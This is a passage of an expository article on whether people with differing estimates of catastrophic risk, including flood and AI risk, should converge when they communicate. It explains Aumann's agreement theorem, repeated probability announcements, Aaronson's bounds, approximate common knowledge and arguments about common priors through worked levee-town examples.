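# Whether parties with different models of catastrophic risk converge when they communicate

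## What it means for two parties to hold different models of a risk

People's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, such as a dam failure, a pandemic or a disaster from artificial intelligence, often differ widely. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have asked since at least the 1970s whether people who disagree in this way should converge when they talk, and forecasting researchers have more recently brought them together to see whether they do. The answer depends on why the parties disagree, what they tell each other (a probability, a piece of evidence or a whole picture of how the world works) and what counts as convergence. This section uses the example of a town behind a levee to explain the few terms from probability theory needed here.

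### States, information and belief

Suppose the town floods in a given week if heavy rain falls while the levee is weak, and not otherwise. A *state* is a complete description of one way the world could be, in the respects that matter to the question. There are four states here, because heavy rain either falls or doesn't, and the levee is either weak or not. An *event* is a set of states. "Heavy rain falls" contains two of the four, and "the town floods" contains one. A person's *prior* is the probability they assign to an event before taking some piece of information into account. Say heavy rain and a weak levee each have a prior probability of 10%, and neither affects the probability of the other.

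| Rain | Levee | Prior probability | Does the town flood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | weak | 1% | yes |
| heavy | sound | 9% | no |
| light | weak | 9% | no |
| light | sound | 81% | no |

A hydrologist who reads the rain gauge but cannot see the levee can sort the possible states into two groups, heavy rain and light rain. Within each group, she cannot tell whether the levee is weak or sound. This division is her *information partition*. An engineer who inspects the levee but not the gauge has a different partition, which groups the states by whether the levee is weak or sound. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses these few concepts in a very short proof, and much of the later theory starts from it.

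A *posterior* is the probability a person holds after taking the information into account. If the gauge shows heavy rain, the hydrologist rules out the two light-rain states and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 100%. The remaining states had a total probability of 10%, including 1% for a flood, so her posterior for a flood is 10%.

The same step can also be written using odds. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a 1% chance of flooding means odds of 1 to 99. A *likelihood ratio* is the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. It equals how often the evidence turns up when the event happens, divided by how often it turns up when the event does not. Heavy rain accompanies every flood but falls in only 9 of every 99 weeks without one, so the ratio is 11. Odds of 1 to 99 become 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, which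 is 10% again. This form is often more useful in an argument because it separates what a person believed beforehand from what the evidence added, so two people can check which one they are arguing about.

The last term is *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If each household on a street reads a flood warning on its own phone, they all know about the flood, but they may not know that their neighbours do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls this weaker condition mutual knowledge. Once a warden reads the warning aloud at a street meeting, it becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river. When two people who trust each other share their probabilities, those probabilities become common knowledge in the same way.

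### Why two people give different probabilities

The simplest reason two parties disagree about a risk is that they have seen different evidence. A hydrologist who has read the gauge puts the risk at 10%, while a neighbour with the same prior who has not looked puts it at 1%. Communication should be able to resolve this kind of disagreement, because Aumann's theorem shows that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge.

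They may also have started from different priors. A second hydrologist might read the same gauge but begin with a 50% chance that the levee is weak. After the heavy rain, this hydrologist says 50% where the first says 10%, even though they agree about the gauge. Theorists disagree about whether reasonable people can differ like this. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree "heartily", but he thought this evidence against Harsanyi was inconclusive, since each may suspect the other of some systematic bias in handling the information.

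Finally, their models may contain different variables. A *model* is the set of variables a person considers and how that person thinks they produce the outcome. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2020) describes two investors who want to know whether a share price will rise. One looks at the firm's debts, sales and profit margin, the other at past prices and trading volumes, and each leaves out most of what the other studies. Flood maps differ in the same way. The United States' Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps flooding from rivers and the coast. The First Street Foundation, a nonprofit, published a model that adds rainfall, sea-level rise and streams without gauges. It nearly doubled the estimated number of properties at risk in a 1-in-100-year flood, according to ENR's *First Street Foundation Model Expands Flood Risk Parameters*. An extra variable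 can also lower the estimate. When Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024), in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, added 153,280 street drain inlets to a model of Los Angeles County, the estimated number of people in the flood zone fell by 32%.

A person who ignores street drains has no opinion about them for evidence to revise, so a missing variable differs from an extreme prior, such as the belief that drains are very unlikely to matter. The states in this person's model do not distinguish a blocked drain from a clear one, so news of a blocked drain can affect their estimate only if it also carries information about a variable they do use. Mailath and Samuelson give a further reason for this distinction. Letting a theorist assign people any priors at all puts very little constraint on the theory, whereas people with different models can still share a prior over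 the variables they have in common.

In a real dispute the three causes are usually mixed, and the parties' estimates alone are not enough to tell which are present. A rough test is for the parties to share all their evidence. If their estimates then converge, they had seen different evidence. If the estimates still differ although both parties agree on how the evidence bears on the question, different priors are the more likely cause. If one party cannot see why the other brought up the evidence at all, they are probably working with different variables.

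### Four things that "converge" can mean

Agreement on a probability is the easiest kind of agreement to measure. *Convergence*, in the plain sense, means that the distance between two parties' probabilities shrinks. The parties can converge on an inaccurate probability, as when a hydrologist relies on a broken gauge and persuades the whole town.

The parties can also come to share their *pooled information*, meaning everything they know between them. Suppose the hydrologist has seen heavy rain, the engineer has found the levee weak, and each puts the chance of a flood at 10%. They already agree, but anyone who knew both facts would be certain of a flood. Exchanging probabilities would be enough for them to learn this if each knew what the other was in a position to observe. The hydrologist, for example, could infer that the levee is weak, because the engineer would otherwise have said zero.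 *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people who exchange only probabilities can settle on a different probability than they would have reached by exchanging their evidence, although such cases are rare in the paper's analysis.

Parties who share a model of a risk may still reach different estimates, because they may give its variables different values. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an extreme case. Two sets of estimates used the same simple model for the risk that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. The results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

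Two parties can also agree on what to do without any of the other three kinds of agreement. If sandbags cost $1,000 and would prevent $20,000 of damage, they are worth filling at any flood probability above 5%, so a neighbour who estimates 10% and one who estimates 40% can agree to fill them. Conversely, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of predictions about advanced AI, that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently because they want different things, have different options or tolerate different amounts of risk.

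### The same number for incompatible reasons

Two officials in the levee town might both put the chance of a flood this winter at 10% for different reasons. One expects the river to come over the levee and is sure the storm drains can cope. The other is sure the levee is high enough but expects rainwater to collect behind it because the drains are too small. If they compared only their probabilities, they would appear to agree completely, but one wants to spend the budget on raising the levee and the other on bigger drains. If they talked longer and found that both dangers were real, each with a 10% chance, and independent, both should raise their estimate of the chance of a flood to 19%.

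Two sources of flood data for Los Angeles County gave similar totals for the number of people exposed but disagreed about where the flooding would be. Schubert and colleagues compared First Street's national flood data with PRIMo, a local model with more detail on the terrain, channels and levees. For a flood with a 1% chance in any year, First Street's data gave 495,000 people exposed and PRIMo gave 425,000, a difference of 14%. But only 24% of the ground that at least one source showed under 30 centimetres of water or more was flooded in both. First Street's data had about three times as much flooded ground as PRIMo in the foothills, and little more than half as much along the main river channels. Across the county's 85 municipalities, the counts of exposed people typically differed by a factor of four. An official could use either source for the county total, but would get different answers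 from them about which neighbourhood to protect.

*A Sketch of Good Communication*, an essay on how to discuss forecasts of human-level AI, concludes that two models which recommend different strategies do not agree merely because they predict the same date. But it adds that when two very different models coincide in many places, this is some evidence that both capture something real. A single shared number is weak evidence of this, because there are many ways to arrive at it.

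### Why catastrophes are a hard case

People who disagree about an ordinary hazard can wait to see what happens. Weather forecasters, for example, issue probabilities constantly and soon learn the outcomes. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters can give reliable probabilities, meaning that when they say there is a 30% chance of rain, it rains about three times in ten.

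Experience corrects beliefs about floods in the same way, but more slowly. Suppose one resident thinks the town floods in 10% of years and another thinks 1%. If the years are independent, thirty years without a flood have a probability of about 4% on the first view and 74% on the second. The likelihood ratio is about 17 in favour of the lower figure, so an onlooker who began undecided between the two should by then clearly favour it.

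The same two people might instead disagree about a catastrophe that can happen only once, with one giving it a 10% chance over the coming century and the other 1%. If the century passes safely, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1, so a hundred years without a catastrophe gives them almost no evidence about who was right. If the catastrophe happens, the ratio is 10 in favour of the higher figure, but there may be nobody left to calculate it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, concluded that trial and error is useless against dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because nobody gets to learn from the error.

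Past experience is a poor guide to the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers in the same city, a comparison group that statisticians call a reference class. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a catastrophe from AI has no such class, though it grants that this is a matter of degree, with coin tosses at one end of the scale and car accidents further along. Beard and colleagues explain that no observer could find a past event that would have prevented observers from existing, so the absence of such an event from history is little evidence of how likely it was. Researchers call this the anthropic shadow. The historical record can also mislead when people heed a warning and prevent the event.

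People still have some evidence. They can extrapolate from smaller disasters, study near misses, or break an unprecedented event into steps that have each happened before. But these methods require judgement throughout, and the influenza estimates show how widely judgements can differ. Beard and colleagues conclude that when evidence is this sparse, priors matter far more than in most of science, where accumulating data make up for a poor prior. The parties therefore cannot rely on events to settle their disagreement, and any correction in the meantime has to come largely from each other.

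Disagreement about AI risk fits this description. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) have no resolved forecasts to check themselves against. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about its timing and risk. They offer this as an observation in a review and did not measure it. If it is right, unequal information cannot fully explain the gap, and differences in priors or variables must account for part of it.

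Researchers have since tested what happens when people talk in such a case. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which specialists in catastrophic risks worked alongside superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The question therefore has two parts. The first is what should happen, in theory, when parties with the same prior, different priors or different variables talk to each other. The second is what did happen when people who disagree about AI risk explained their reasons to one another.

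## What an exchange of probabilities does when both start from the same prior

Suppose two people with the same prior have observed different things and tell each other only their probabilities, not what they saw. It is not obvious that they should end up agreeing. Aumann proved the central theorem, and later papers showed how a conversation reaches agreement, how long it can take and how much of their knowledge it can leave unused.

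### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two people have quite different information and neither knows what the other's information is.

The proof depends on an exact definition of common knowledge, which is easiest to see in an example. There are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and two people, Alice and Bob. Alice's information partition has three groups, or *cells*: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. If the true state is 1, Alice knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

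Both therefore know that the state is not 9, but this is not common knowledge. As far as Bob can tell, the state might be 4. In state 4, Alice would think 6 is possible. In state 6, Bob would think 8 is possible, and in state 8, Alice would think 9 is possible. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach from the true one. Here such chains reach all nine states, so Alice and Bob have no common knowledge about which state they are in.

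With other partitions, the states may fall into separate blocks that no chain connects. This division is the *meet* of the two partitions, the finest partition that is coarser than both. Each block therefore consists of whole cells of Alice's partition and also of whole cells of Bob's. An event is common knowledge when it contains the entire block that includes the true state.

For the proof, let A be the event and M be the block that contains the true state. Let *a* be Alice's posterior for A and *b* be Bob's.

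1. Alice's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals *a* in every one of her cells inside M.
2. In each of those cells, the probability of A and the cell together is *a* times the probability of the cell, because that is what a posterior of *a* means.
3. Adding up over all of Alice's cells in M gives p(A and M) = *a* × p(M).
4. The same argument with Bob's cells gives p(A and M) = *b* × p(M), so *a* = *b*.

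Both posteriors equal the probability of A given M, which is also the probability an eavesdropper would assign if they knew only what was common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

### What each assumption does

The common prior matters in the last two steps, where the same p appears in both equations. If Alice and Bob had different priors, each posterior would equal that person's own prior probability of A given M, and the two could differ.

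Common knowledge keeps each posterior constant across M. Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough, as Aumann showed with an example that has four equally likely states. Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the event is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's posterior, because he would hold 1/3 in either of the states she thinks possible. Bob knows Alice's, because hers is 1/2 in every state. They can still disagree because their posteriors are not common knowledge. Bob thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

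Bob now says "one third" aloud. Alice already knew that was his probability, but the announcement publicly rules out state 4, where he would have said 1. If the state were 3, Alice would now be sure that the event had not happened, so when she says "one half", Bob can rule out state 3. His posterior rises to 1/2, which ends the disagreement even though his announcement told Alice nothing new about his opinion.

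Bob could draw that conclusion only because he knew what Alice would have said in each state. The theorem assumes that both parties know each other's partitions. Aumann regarded this as harmless, since a complete description of a state includes how each person gets their information. The computer scientist Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, accepts this but points out that the states must then describe what is in both parties' heads. It is unclear how a brain could represent every possible condition of another brain of the same size. Aaronson suggests that only a small part of each brain bears on any one topic, but he leaves the puzzle unsolved.

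Including so much in the states also makes the common prior a much stronger assumption. Alice and Bob must agree on how likely each of them is to misread a gauge, and on how likely each is to mean a particular thing by "flood". Aaronson notes that a common prior would cover every way of parsing an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. Many everyday explanations of disagreement, such as talking past each other or using different criteria, therefore count as failures of the common prior in this framework.

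The parties must also report their probabilities honestly, trust each other to do so, and update without error.

### How repeated announcements lead to agreement

Announcing a probability does not immediately settle a disagreement, because the listener may change their mind on hearing it. Hanson (2002) observes in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that an announcement makes common knowledge of the opinion the speaker held at the time, but not of the opinions the two parties hold afterwards.

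Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who tosses it once and sees heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and someone who sees tails gives 1/3. If each knows that the other made exactly one toss, each can work out the other's result, and both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses would also lead to 2/3, and one head in four would also lead to 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own tosses, and they may still disagree after one exchange. They then have to announce their revised probabilities and revise again.

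Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied the general form of this exchange. One person states a probability. The listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have stated a different one, recalculates and replies, and the first speaker then does the same. With finitely many cells, the announcements eventually stop ruling out states. The current probabilities are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

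The nine-state example shows the process at work. Let the event be {3, 4} and the true state 1, and let Alice speak first.

| Speaker | Announcement | States it publicly rules out | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Alice's initial cell is {1, 2, 3}, where one of the three states belongs to the event, so she says 1/3. She would also say 1/3 in {4, 5, 6} but 0 in {7, 8, 9}, so her announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9. Bob's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, where two of the four states belong to the event, so he says 1/2. In states 5 and 6 he would have said 0, because those would be the only states left in his cell after Alice's announcement, and neither belongs to the event.

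Alice then says 1/3 again. If the true state were 4, her cell would have been {4, 5, 6}, Bob's announcement would have left her with only state 4, and she would have said 1. Bob therefore rules out state 4 and lowers his probability to 1/3.

Bob changes his mind only after Alice's second announcement, which is identical to her first. Alice never changes her opinion, and Bob does not compromise between their two figures. He uses hers only as evidence of what she has seen. A listener who did not know the partitions might think that Alice was stubborn and that Bob gave in.

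Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number *n*, there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities for *n* − 1 steps and agree only at the last. Each repetition still rules out some states. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they construct a pair who each say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. They also prove that any finite sequence of probabilities could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, except that if one claims certainty by saying 0 or 1, the other must agree at once.

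This makes it hard to tell from a transcript whether the participants are rational. The theory allows an expert's opinion to stay fixed while the other person's repeatedly rises and falls. To show that such a pair is irrational, an observer would need to know what each of them could have seen, or have evidence from more than one conversation.

### Agreement without pooled information

In the nine-state example, Alice and Bob reach the same answer they would have reached by sharing all their information, but this does not always happen. Suppose each of them tosses a fair coin that the other cannot see, and the question is whether the two coins match. Alice says 1/2 whether her coin shows heads or tails, because Bob's coin is equally likely to match either. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. These announcements reveal nothing about the coins, so the two agree on 1/2 immediately and never move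 from it, although either of them could settle the question for the other by saying how their own coin landed.

A listener can learn from an announced probability only if the speaker would have announced a different one after seeing something else. The hydrologist and the engineer in the levee town could learn from each other's figures because each would have given a probability of zero after a different observation.

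A slight bias in the coins is enough to change the result. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Alice says 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails. Bob can then infer what she saw and answer with certainty. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found such failures to be rare in the sense that they depend on an exact coincidence between the numbers, which almost any small change removes.

That is less reassuring for people than for ideal calculators. Someone who rounds both 49% and 51% to "about fifty-fifty" gives the same answer after different observations, so the listener can't tell which one they made. Few people state the probability of a catastrophe precisely enough for a listener to infer the observation behind it. Even with precise figures, the listener would have to know the speaker's partition. In practice, it is often much easier to tell the other person what one saw.

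### How many announcements agreement takes

Aaronson initially suspected that honest, rational people might fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. To reach exact agreement, they may have to exchange everything they know. He therefore asked only that their two probabilities differ by no more than ε, with a chance of at least 1 − δ under their common prior. He proved that taking turns to announce their probabilities achieves this within 1/(δε²) announcements.

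One of his examples is the chance that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. He thinks the world would be remarkably different if any two people could come within 25 percentage points of each other on this three times out of four. That level of agreement (ε = δ = 1/4) takes at most 64 announcements, and coming within 10 points nine times out of ten takes at most 1,000. The bound does not depend on how much the parties know.

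The proof tracks the average square of a person's probability over all the states, weighted by the prior. This average cannot exceed 1. When Bob revises after hearing Alice's figure, his average square exceeds hers by exactly the average squared gap between her figure and his new one. As long as the two differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each announcement raises the average square by more than δε², so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. In the nine-state example, the average square is 2/27 for Alice at the start, 3/27 for Bob after he hears her, and 4/27 for Alice after she hears him. It then stops rising because they agree.

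The messages can also be very short. Alice and Bob can both work out what probability a third person, Charlie, would assign if he heard the whole conversation but had no private information. Each of them can then say only whether their own probability is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it. Aaronson's bound on the number of messages depends on ε and δ in the same way as before but is about 3,000 times larger, and he did not try to tighten it.

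These are upper limits, and some conversations come close to them. Aaronson constructed cases in which each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, so the parties need nearly 1/ε² turns. In the same cases, a single deliberately noisy message from each party would be enough.

The calculation is a much bigger obstacle than the length of the conversation. Aaronson gave a procedure by which people with limited computing power can imitate ideal reasoners so well that nobody could tell the difference from their messages. The work it requires does not grow with the amount they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the modest sea-level target, that expression equals 262,144, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical. His results count against the idea that ideal reasoners fail to agree because they would have to talk for too long,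 but they are much less informative about whether two real people could do the calculation. He concludes that attention should return to why people's priors differ.

Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki proved in 1990 that a group with a common prior will also reach agreement if its members share their probabilities privately, one listener at a time. They will all arrive at the same probability after finitely many messages, provided that everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners and every link in the network continues to be used. Aaronson's bound for such a group is proportional to the number of people and to the square of the longest route a message has to take. If ten people pass messages one way round a ring, that route has nine steps. If the same ten all talk through a chairperson, it has two, which makes the bound about twenty times smaller.

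### Quick agreement can be a poor guide

Aaronson's bound limits the number of messages before the parties first agree. They may disagree again at the next step, and what they agree on may make poor use of what they know. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how bad the outcome can be when two people with shared interests have to choose an action, in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. In their version, instead of a probability, each person announces the action that currently looks best.

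Bedaywi and colleagues found cases in which the parties immediately agree on an action that is far from the best one. The possible loss depends on the fewest bits they would need to exchange to find the best action. If that number is ten, the action they agree on may be worth no more than 1/32 as much as the best one. The researchers therefore define *lasting agreement*, the point after which no further announcement could change the agreed action. Lasting agreement guarantees an action worth at least that much, but it may take very long to reach. In some cases the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of different observations each party might have made, even though a party could report one of a million possible observations outright in 20 bits.

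Agreement also becomes less reliable as the same information is split among more people. If ten people each flip a fair coin, see only their own result, and are asked for the probability that the total number of heads is even, all ten will say 1/2. Even if nine of them showed each other their coins, those nine would still say 1/2.

In these cases each observation is useless until it is combined with the other, and together they settle the question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examines the opposite situation, in which, roughly, each party's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's, as with two weather stations a mile apart. Under a precise version of this condition, called rectangle substitutes, parties who nearly agree are also close to the answer that their pooled information supports, and they stay in fairly close agreement afterwards. Before taking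 comfort from an agreed figure, the parties should therefore ask whether they were looking at much the same evidence or at different parts of it. Disagreements about how a catastrophe might happen often involve separate parts, such as the rain and the levee.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

Conversations in practice don't reach common knowledge, because a message may get lost and each party may wonder whether the other was listening. If a little doubt made the theorem fail completely, it would not apply to real conversations.

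An event is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to the claim that everyone does, and so on without end. Common knowledge corresponds to a *p* of 1. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe a theorem by Monderer and Samet, which Neeman later sharpened. If two people with a common prior have common *p*-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − *p*. At a *p* of 95%, they differ by at most 5 percentage points.

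*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) distinguishes two ways the parties can fall short of common knowledge. They may not be fully able to tell whether they are in the situation where they share the knowledge, which the paper measures by δ. Within that situation, what they think they know may sometimes be false, which it measures by ε. (These differ from Aaronson's δ and ε.) As long as both are small, the posteriors can differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), which is about 14 percentage points if both are 5%. The paper also extends the approach to conversations over a noisy channel.

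Pawlowitsch and colleagues also cover people who give ranges instead of exact figures. If Alice and Bob share a prior, and it is common knowledge that her probability lies in one range and his in another, the ranges must overlap. For example, a specialist and a colleague who share a prior cannot have common knowledge that the specialist's probability is between 5% and 10% and the colleague's is between 30% and 50%.

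Small doubts about what the other person heard therefore cannot explain large disagreements. If one person stays at 1% and another at 40%, *p* can be at most 61%. Two people who have argued face to face for an hour are much surer than that of each other's opinions, so another assumption must be false.

### Why nobody can announce the direction of the next disagreement

Most of these results describe the end of a conversation, when opinions have stopped changing. Hanson doubted that they reveal much about real discussions, partly because people keep acquiring new private information and may never reach that end. He proved a result that applies at any point in a conversation. If two people share a prior, neither can ever tell the other whether the other's later estimate will be higher or lower than the speaker's current one, even if both keep learning new things in the meantime.

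The proof uses the same averaging argument as Aumann's. Within a block of the meet, Alice's probability and her forecast of Bob's later probability both average to the prior probability of the event given that block, so the difference between them averages to zero. If it is common knowledge that the difference is never negative, it must be zero in every state in the block, because a positive value in one state would require a negative value in another.

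Alice may still foresee a disagreement privately. In the nine-state example, when she first says 1/3, she knows that Bob will reply with 1/2. If her cell had been {4, 5, 6}, she would have expected a reply of 1/6 on average, and the two differences from 1/3 cancel out. But she cannot announce her forecast and be right. If she said "one third, and I expect you to come out higher", Bob would realise that her cell was {1, 2, 3} and would answer 1/3.

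Aaronson applies the result to a discussion about whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice then says 90%. In theory, Bob's next figure should average 90%, so 85% and 95% are both unsurprising replies, whereas common sense suggests he might go up only to 10% or 15% out of respect for her. Aaronson says Alice herself should expect this average, which goes slightly too far, since the nine-state example shows that she may privately know better. The expectation is right for someone who has heard Alice's figure and knows nothing else about what either of them has seen.

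Ordinary arguments routinely follow a pattern that could never occur between two rational people with the same prior. Hanson's essay *We Can't Foresee to Disagree* gives the example of someone who says that it will probably rain tomorrow, but that in an hour the listener will probably think it won't. When one person says it won't rain and another replies that it will, the second can be fairly sure that the first won't become even more confident of rain than the second is.

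This gives people who disagree a way to test themselves. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a dam will fail this decade at 20% and another puts it at 1%. Before they talk further, each writes down whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own current one, and shows the other the note. If the first engineer writes "below" and the second writes "above", and both are repeatedly right, they are not behaving like honest, rational people with a common prior.

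A single conversation shows little about whether two people are rational, because rational people could produce almost any sequence of probabilities. A test needs the forecasts they have shown each other over many exchanges. Hanson thought that such a test would be easier than testing the older theorems, but still far from easy.

Failing the test also does not identify the cause. The engineers may have different priors, doubt each other's honesty, or make mistakes in reasoning. Hanson's essay limits the last possibility a little, because people who share a prior but make errors can foresee only disagreements that come from those errors, and only if they also disagree about something that information has no bearing on.

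*Diverging Opinions* (2012) reports a laboratory experiment that points to one common cause of persistent disagreement. Subjects went on disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, but not the same kind of information when they received it directly. The suggested explanation is that they were too sceptical of other people's decision-making. A person like this would largely ignore a colleague's estimate that a dam has a 20% chance of failing, but might well be moved by a photograph of a crack in it.

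## Different priors and different readings of the same evidence

The results so far all assume a common prior. Theorists have argued for decades about whether rational people must share one. They have also asked how much the assumption matters, since people who see the same evidence might end up agreeing even if their priors differ.

### Whether rational people must share a prior

Most economic theory assumes a common prior. In the theory of choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a person's choices reveal both how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let the values differ between people but not the probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person.

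Aumann defended the assumption of common priors by appealing to Harsanyi's principle that only different information justifies different probabilities. A more common defence is that people who live in the same world and talk to each other gain so much shared experience that their early differences stop mattering. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, call this the typical justification, but their results cast doubt on it.

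The case against the common prior assumption starts from everyday observation. By Aumann's theorem, people with a common prior cannot knowingly hold different probabilities, yet scientists who have read each other's papers for decades do, as do jurors at the end of a long trial. Morris argued that a theory which rules out open disagreement among apparently rational people will miss important features of the world. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that this argument also requires everyone to know which prior they share, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on. Two scientists might respond to evidence in exactly the same way without either being sure that the other does. Lederman constructs cases in which people with a common prior openly disagree, so open disagreement doesn't prove that two people's priors differ.

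We can't tell from people's choices whether their priors differ, either. A resident who buys flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may dread one. In the standard theory, decisions depend only on each outcome's probability multiplied by its value, so an economist could assume that everyone has the same prior and attribute all differences in their choices to their values. Hanson's essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* points out that one could equally well assume the same values and attribute all the differences to priors. It adds that neither assumption helps people who distinguish "unlikely" from "unimportant".

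### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) sought a reason for common priors that did not simply declare them rational. He noted that every prior has a cause, such as a person's genes or upbringing, and that some causes would discredit it. Someone who learned that an experimenter had altered their brain to make them believe that fleas sing would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson argued that being more optimistic than one's sister because of genes inherited by chance might be just as irrational as keeping that belief.

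The standard theory cannot express this thought, because in it everyone's prior is common knowledge and nobody can wonder what prior they might have had instead. Hanson therefore added an earlier, imaginary stage at which a person does not yet know which prior they or anyone else will receive. The person then has a *pre-prior*, which gives a probability to every combination of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to people. For Alice, Bob and an event E, the argument has four steps.

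1. Alice's prior should equal the probability she would reach by starting from her pre-prior and learning which priors everyone had received. Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*. If *q* is her pre-prior, then *q*(E, given that Alice has prior P and Bob has prior R) = P(E).
2. If Alice and Bob had received each other's priors, the same condition would give *q*(E, given that Alice has R and Bob has P) = R(E).
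3. If Alice thinks E is equally likely whether or not the priors were swapped, the left-hand sides of these two equations are equal. Therefore P(E) = R(E).
4. Ordinary processes such as genetic inheritance treat Alice and Bob alike, so a swap would have had no connection with E.

Therefore, if Alice accepts that her prior and Bob's have this kind of origin, she cannot think it rational for them to differ about E. The argument relies only on consistency among one person's beliefs, so it does not require her and Bob to share a pre-prior.

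Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute the disagreement to different priors, each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior has no such connection with the facts, except through their own prior. But under Mendel's rules, the size of the universe has no bearing on which sibling inherits a gene for optimism.

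A critic can reject the first step because nobody was ever at the imaginary stage, and Hanson himself describes the beliefs held there as counterfactual. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the economist Faruk Gul questioned whether a common prior makes sense when no such earlier stage exists. Circularity is also a problem, because a person who asks whether their prior came from a reliable process has to use some prior to answer. Even an admiring essay, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right".

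The fourth step can be challenged in particular cases. A dam engineer with thirty years' experience of failures may have good reason to trust her sense of the risk more than a newcomer's. Hanson answers that any such advantage in information belongs in her information partition, not her prior, so she could in principle tell the newcomer what she knows. Anyone who accepts the whole argument can no longer justify a disagreement just by saying "we have seen the same evidence, but I am more pessimistic by nature."

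### The hope that shared evidence will be enough

People with different priors may need only more evidence to agree. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart call this hope the optimistic thesis about learning, according to *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026). The best support for the thesis is a theorem on the *merging of opinions* that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962.

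The theorem concerns two people who update correctly on the same endless sequence of observations. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink towards zero.

A long flood record can bring two residents with different priors into agreement. One is 90% sure that the river floods in 10% of years. The other is 99% sure that it floods in only 1% of years, and both regard these as the only two possibilities. If ten floods occur in a century, the likelihood ratio is about 1.9 million in favour of the higher rate. The second resident's odds on the higher rate rise from 1 to 99 to about 19,000 to 1, so both residents are now nearly certain of it.

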